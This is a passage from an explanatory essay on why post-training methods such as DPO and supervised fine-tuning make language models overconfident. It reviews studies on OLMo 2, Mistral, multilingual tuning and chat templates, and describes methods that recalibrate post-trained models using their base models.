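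If judges prefer the favourite answer in 60% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when β times the increase in that answer's log-odds equals ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. With β = 0.1, the log-odds must rise by 4.05, which multiplies the odds by about 58. A model that started at 60% confidence would end at about 99%.

Real preferences may depend little on which answer is right. If judges just prefer full sentences, DPO can make "The capital of France is Paris" more likely than "Paris" without changing the total probability of answering Paris. The argument implies overconfidence only if the preferences favour some answers over others, or if training makes the model's responses less varied overall.

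*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites two more specific explanations. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the models developers train to score responses often give confident ones higher scores, whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe a "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on the preferred response and leaves little for alternatives that might be correct.

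### The Mistral comparison

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B-v0.1: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning (zephyr-7b-sft-full), and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO (zephyr-7b-dpo-full). When the models answered in sentences, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated.

This is what the theory predicts, and the shared base model rules out differences in architecture or pretraining as the cause. But the DPO version has also had more training than the supervised one, on different data. Perhaps any further training on that data would have harmed calibration. Giving the supervised version the same amount of further training, using cross-entropy on only the preferred responses, would separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra training and data.

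We also can't tell from one lineage how general the pattern is. The researchers tested a second pair of supervised and DPO models, the Nous-Hermes-2 versions of Mixtral-8x7B, along with their base model, but they single out the Mistral versions for comparison.

### Can supervised fine-tuning do the same damage?

OLMo 2 is useful here because its developers released checkpoints from successive stages of post-training. *BaseCal* plots calibration for the 7-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA, measuring confidence as the average probability of the tokens in the answer. By this measure, every post-trained checkpoint was worse calibrated than the base model. The table shows the expected calibration error at each stage, along with two other measures of confidence. The final stage used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check.

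| Measure of confidence | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.163 | 0.196 | 0.212 |
| Stated percentage | 0.300 | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Semantic entropy, rescaled to 0–1 | 0.258 | 0.197 | 0.191 |

The first row only partly fits the theory. The error grew with DPO and again with reinforcement learning, but it was already 0.163 after supervised fine-tuning, which uses cross-entropy. The other two measures improved at each later stage. Neither is semantic confidence, but they show that whether each stage makes calibration worse depends on the measure.

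Average token probability can also rise without any change in the answer distribution. Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.7 to "Paris" and then 0.5 to ending the answer there, since it might add more words. The average is 0.6. If fine-tuning teaches the model to stop after the city, the second probability might rise to 0.99 and the average to about 0.85, even though the probability of "Paris" is still 0.7. The OLMo 2 result therefore doesn't show that supervised fine-tuning harmed semantic calibration.

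Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide a more controlled test in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, because they fine-tuned the base models themselves, without preferences or rewards. They tested the models on multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages and measured confidence by comparing the probabilities each model assigned to the listed answers. The table shows the average calibration error for two sets of training data. Some models were also trained with label smoothing, which mixes a little uniform probability into the training targets.

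| Model | Base | OpenHermes data | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 data | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning worsened the calibration of every model, severely for Gemma but only slightly for Mistral. The small effect on Mistral is consistent with what Nakkiran and colleagues found for a supervised version of that model. On a harder benchmark with up to ten options per question, fine-tuning worsened the calibration of Gemma and Llama but slightly improved Mistral's.

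These results fit the theory poorly, but they do not contradict the theorem, because it links calibration to the loss on the same distribution and most of the test languages probably did not appear in the fine-tuning data. In Yoruba, which was absent from that data, the fine-tuned model's confidence rose while its accuracy stayed the same. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations less varied, which can harm calibration on unfamiliar data.

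The fine-tuning data could also cause overconfidence. *BaseCal* cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who attribute some of the miscalibration to overlap between the fine-tuning and pretraining data. If a model can already answer nearly all the fine-tuning questions correctly, training on them could make it overconfident on other questions, much as image classifiers that fit their training images become overconfident on new ones.

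But this defence weakens the theory's prediction about supervised models. Most fine-tuning data doesn't resemble TriviaQA either, so good calibration on TriviaQA would have to carry over from pretraining, and fine-tuning with cross-entropy wouldn't guarantee that.

The results for label smoothing also don't fit the simplest version of the theory well. The smoothed loss is lowest when the probabilities are closer to uniform than the true ones, so it isn't a proper loss for the original answers. Yet it gave better calibration than ordinary cross-entropy in every row of the table, probably because its bias towards low confidence offsets the overconfidence that fine-tuning causes on unfamiliar questions. So when the test questions differ from the training data, calibration must depend on more than whether the loss is proper.

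### The effect of the chat format

Post-trained models usually receive prompts in a chat template, which marks text as coming from a user or an assistant. Nakkiran and colleagues used chat templates for the post-trained models but plain text for the base models, so some of the difference in calibration could come from the prompt format.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of post-training from that of the chat template using base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. On MMLU, the average calibration error of the answer letters was 0.062 for the base models and 0.193 for the post-trained models with plain prompts. Adding the chat template raised it to 0.220, so the template accounted for only about a sixth of the total increase. Although these results are about next-token calibration, they make it unlikely that the prompt explains most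 of the difference in semantic calibration.

The researchers then tested whether the models were more confident in answers presented as their own. They placed the same answer in either the assistant's message or the user's message and asked the models how likely it was to be correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's message, by an average of 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings such as "somewhat high". The proprietary model GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency.

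In the MMLU test, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the assistant's answer, so an "own" answer is one attributed to the model, whether or not the model would have chosen it. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but for answers attributed to the assistant they added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the measure. The prompts also differed slightly in wording; for stated percentages, for example, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

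This bias can't directly explain semantic miscalibration, because semantic confidence doesn't rely on the model's judgement of an answer. It does show that post-training can distort that judgement through a mechanism unrelated to how often the model would give the answer. The base models' stated percentages were also poorly calibrated, with errors from 0.17 to 0.52, so good calibration before post-training doesn't extend to every kind of confidence.

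### Correcting a post-trained model with its base model

If post-training harms calibration, a developer might use the base model to repair it. *BaseCal* does this in two ways, neither of which needs an answer key. In the simpler method, the post-trained model writes an answer, and the base model then computes the probability of each answer token given the question and the preceding tokens. The confidence is the average of these probabilities.

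The other method avoids the extra computation of running a second model. It trains a linear map from the post-trained model's final hidden states to those of the base model, using up to 10,000 questions. The base model's output layer then converts the mapped states into token probabilities.

Across three models and five datasets, the first method reduced the average calibration error by 56% and the second by 50%, compared with the post-trained models' own token probabilities. Compared with the best alternatives that also needed no answer key, they reduced it by 43% and 35%. The table shows the errors for the first method on two of the datasets.

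| Post-trained model | TriviaQA, own confidence | TriviaQA, base model's confidence | Natural Questions, own confidence | Natural Questions, base model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.453 | 0.246 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.112 | 0.556 | 0.316 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.212 | 0.027 | 0.440 | 0.230 |

The linear map works nearly as well as the base model, which suggests that post-training leaves much of the information needed for calibration inside the network. The map also transferred well in tests with Llama, where applying it to a dataset it wasn't trained on left the average error almost unchanged. A temperature fitted with an answer key transferred much worse, increasing the error by 0.089 on average.

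The large errors on Natural Questions don't necessarily mean that base models are semantically miscalibrated there. Suppose the first token of an obscure name has a probability of 0.3 and the three tokens that complete the name each have a probability of 0.99. The average is 0.82, but the model gives that name only about 29% of the time. Averaging over tokens can therefore make a well-calibrated answer distribution look overconfident.

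The base model is also scoring an answer it might not have chosen. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters for multiple-choice questions. The method starts by choosing a temperature that matches the post-trained model's confidence to the base model's. Suppose the base model chooses B with probability 0.4, while the post-trained model chooses C with probability 0.9. If the post-trained model is right on 70% of such questions, lowering its confidence to 0.4 would make it underconfident.

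Luo and colleagues' method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, therefore fits the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option. They report that it reduced average calibration error by up to 15.08% on common benchmarks, including for models available only through an API, such as GPT-4o. In *BaseCal*'s tests on MMLU, the method reduced the error from 0.107 to 0.047 for Llama, from 0.257 to 0.070 for Qwen and from 0.247 to 0.056 for OLMo 2. Using the base model's probabilities directly gave slightly lower errors of 0.038, 0.039 and 0.047, respectively.

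These methods could succeed even if base models were only moderately calibrated. If a model is 90% confident but right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence to a reference value of 70% removes two-thirds of the error, even though 70% is still overconfident. The very low errors on TriviaQA and MMLU are harder to explain this way, and are good evidence that base models' token probabilities contain useful information about correctness on those datasets. But neither method samples the base model's own answers and groups them by meaning, so neither tests whether those answers are semantically calibrated.
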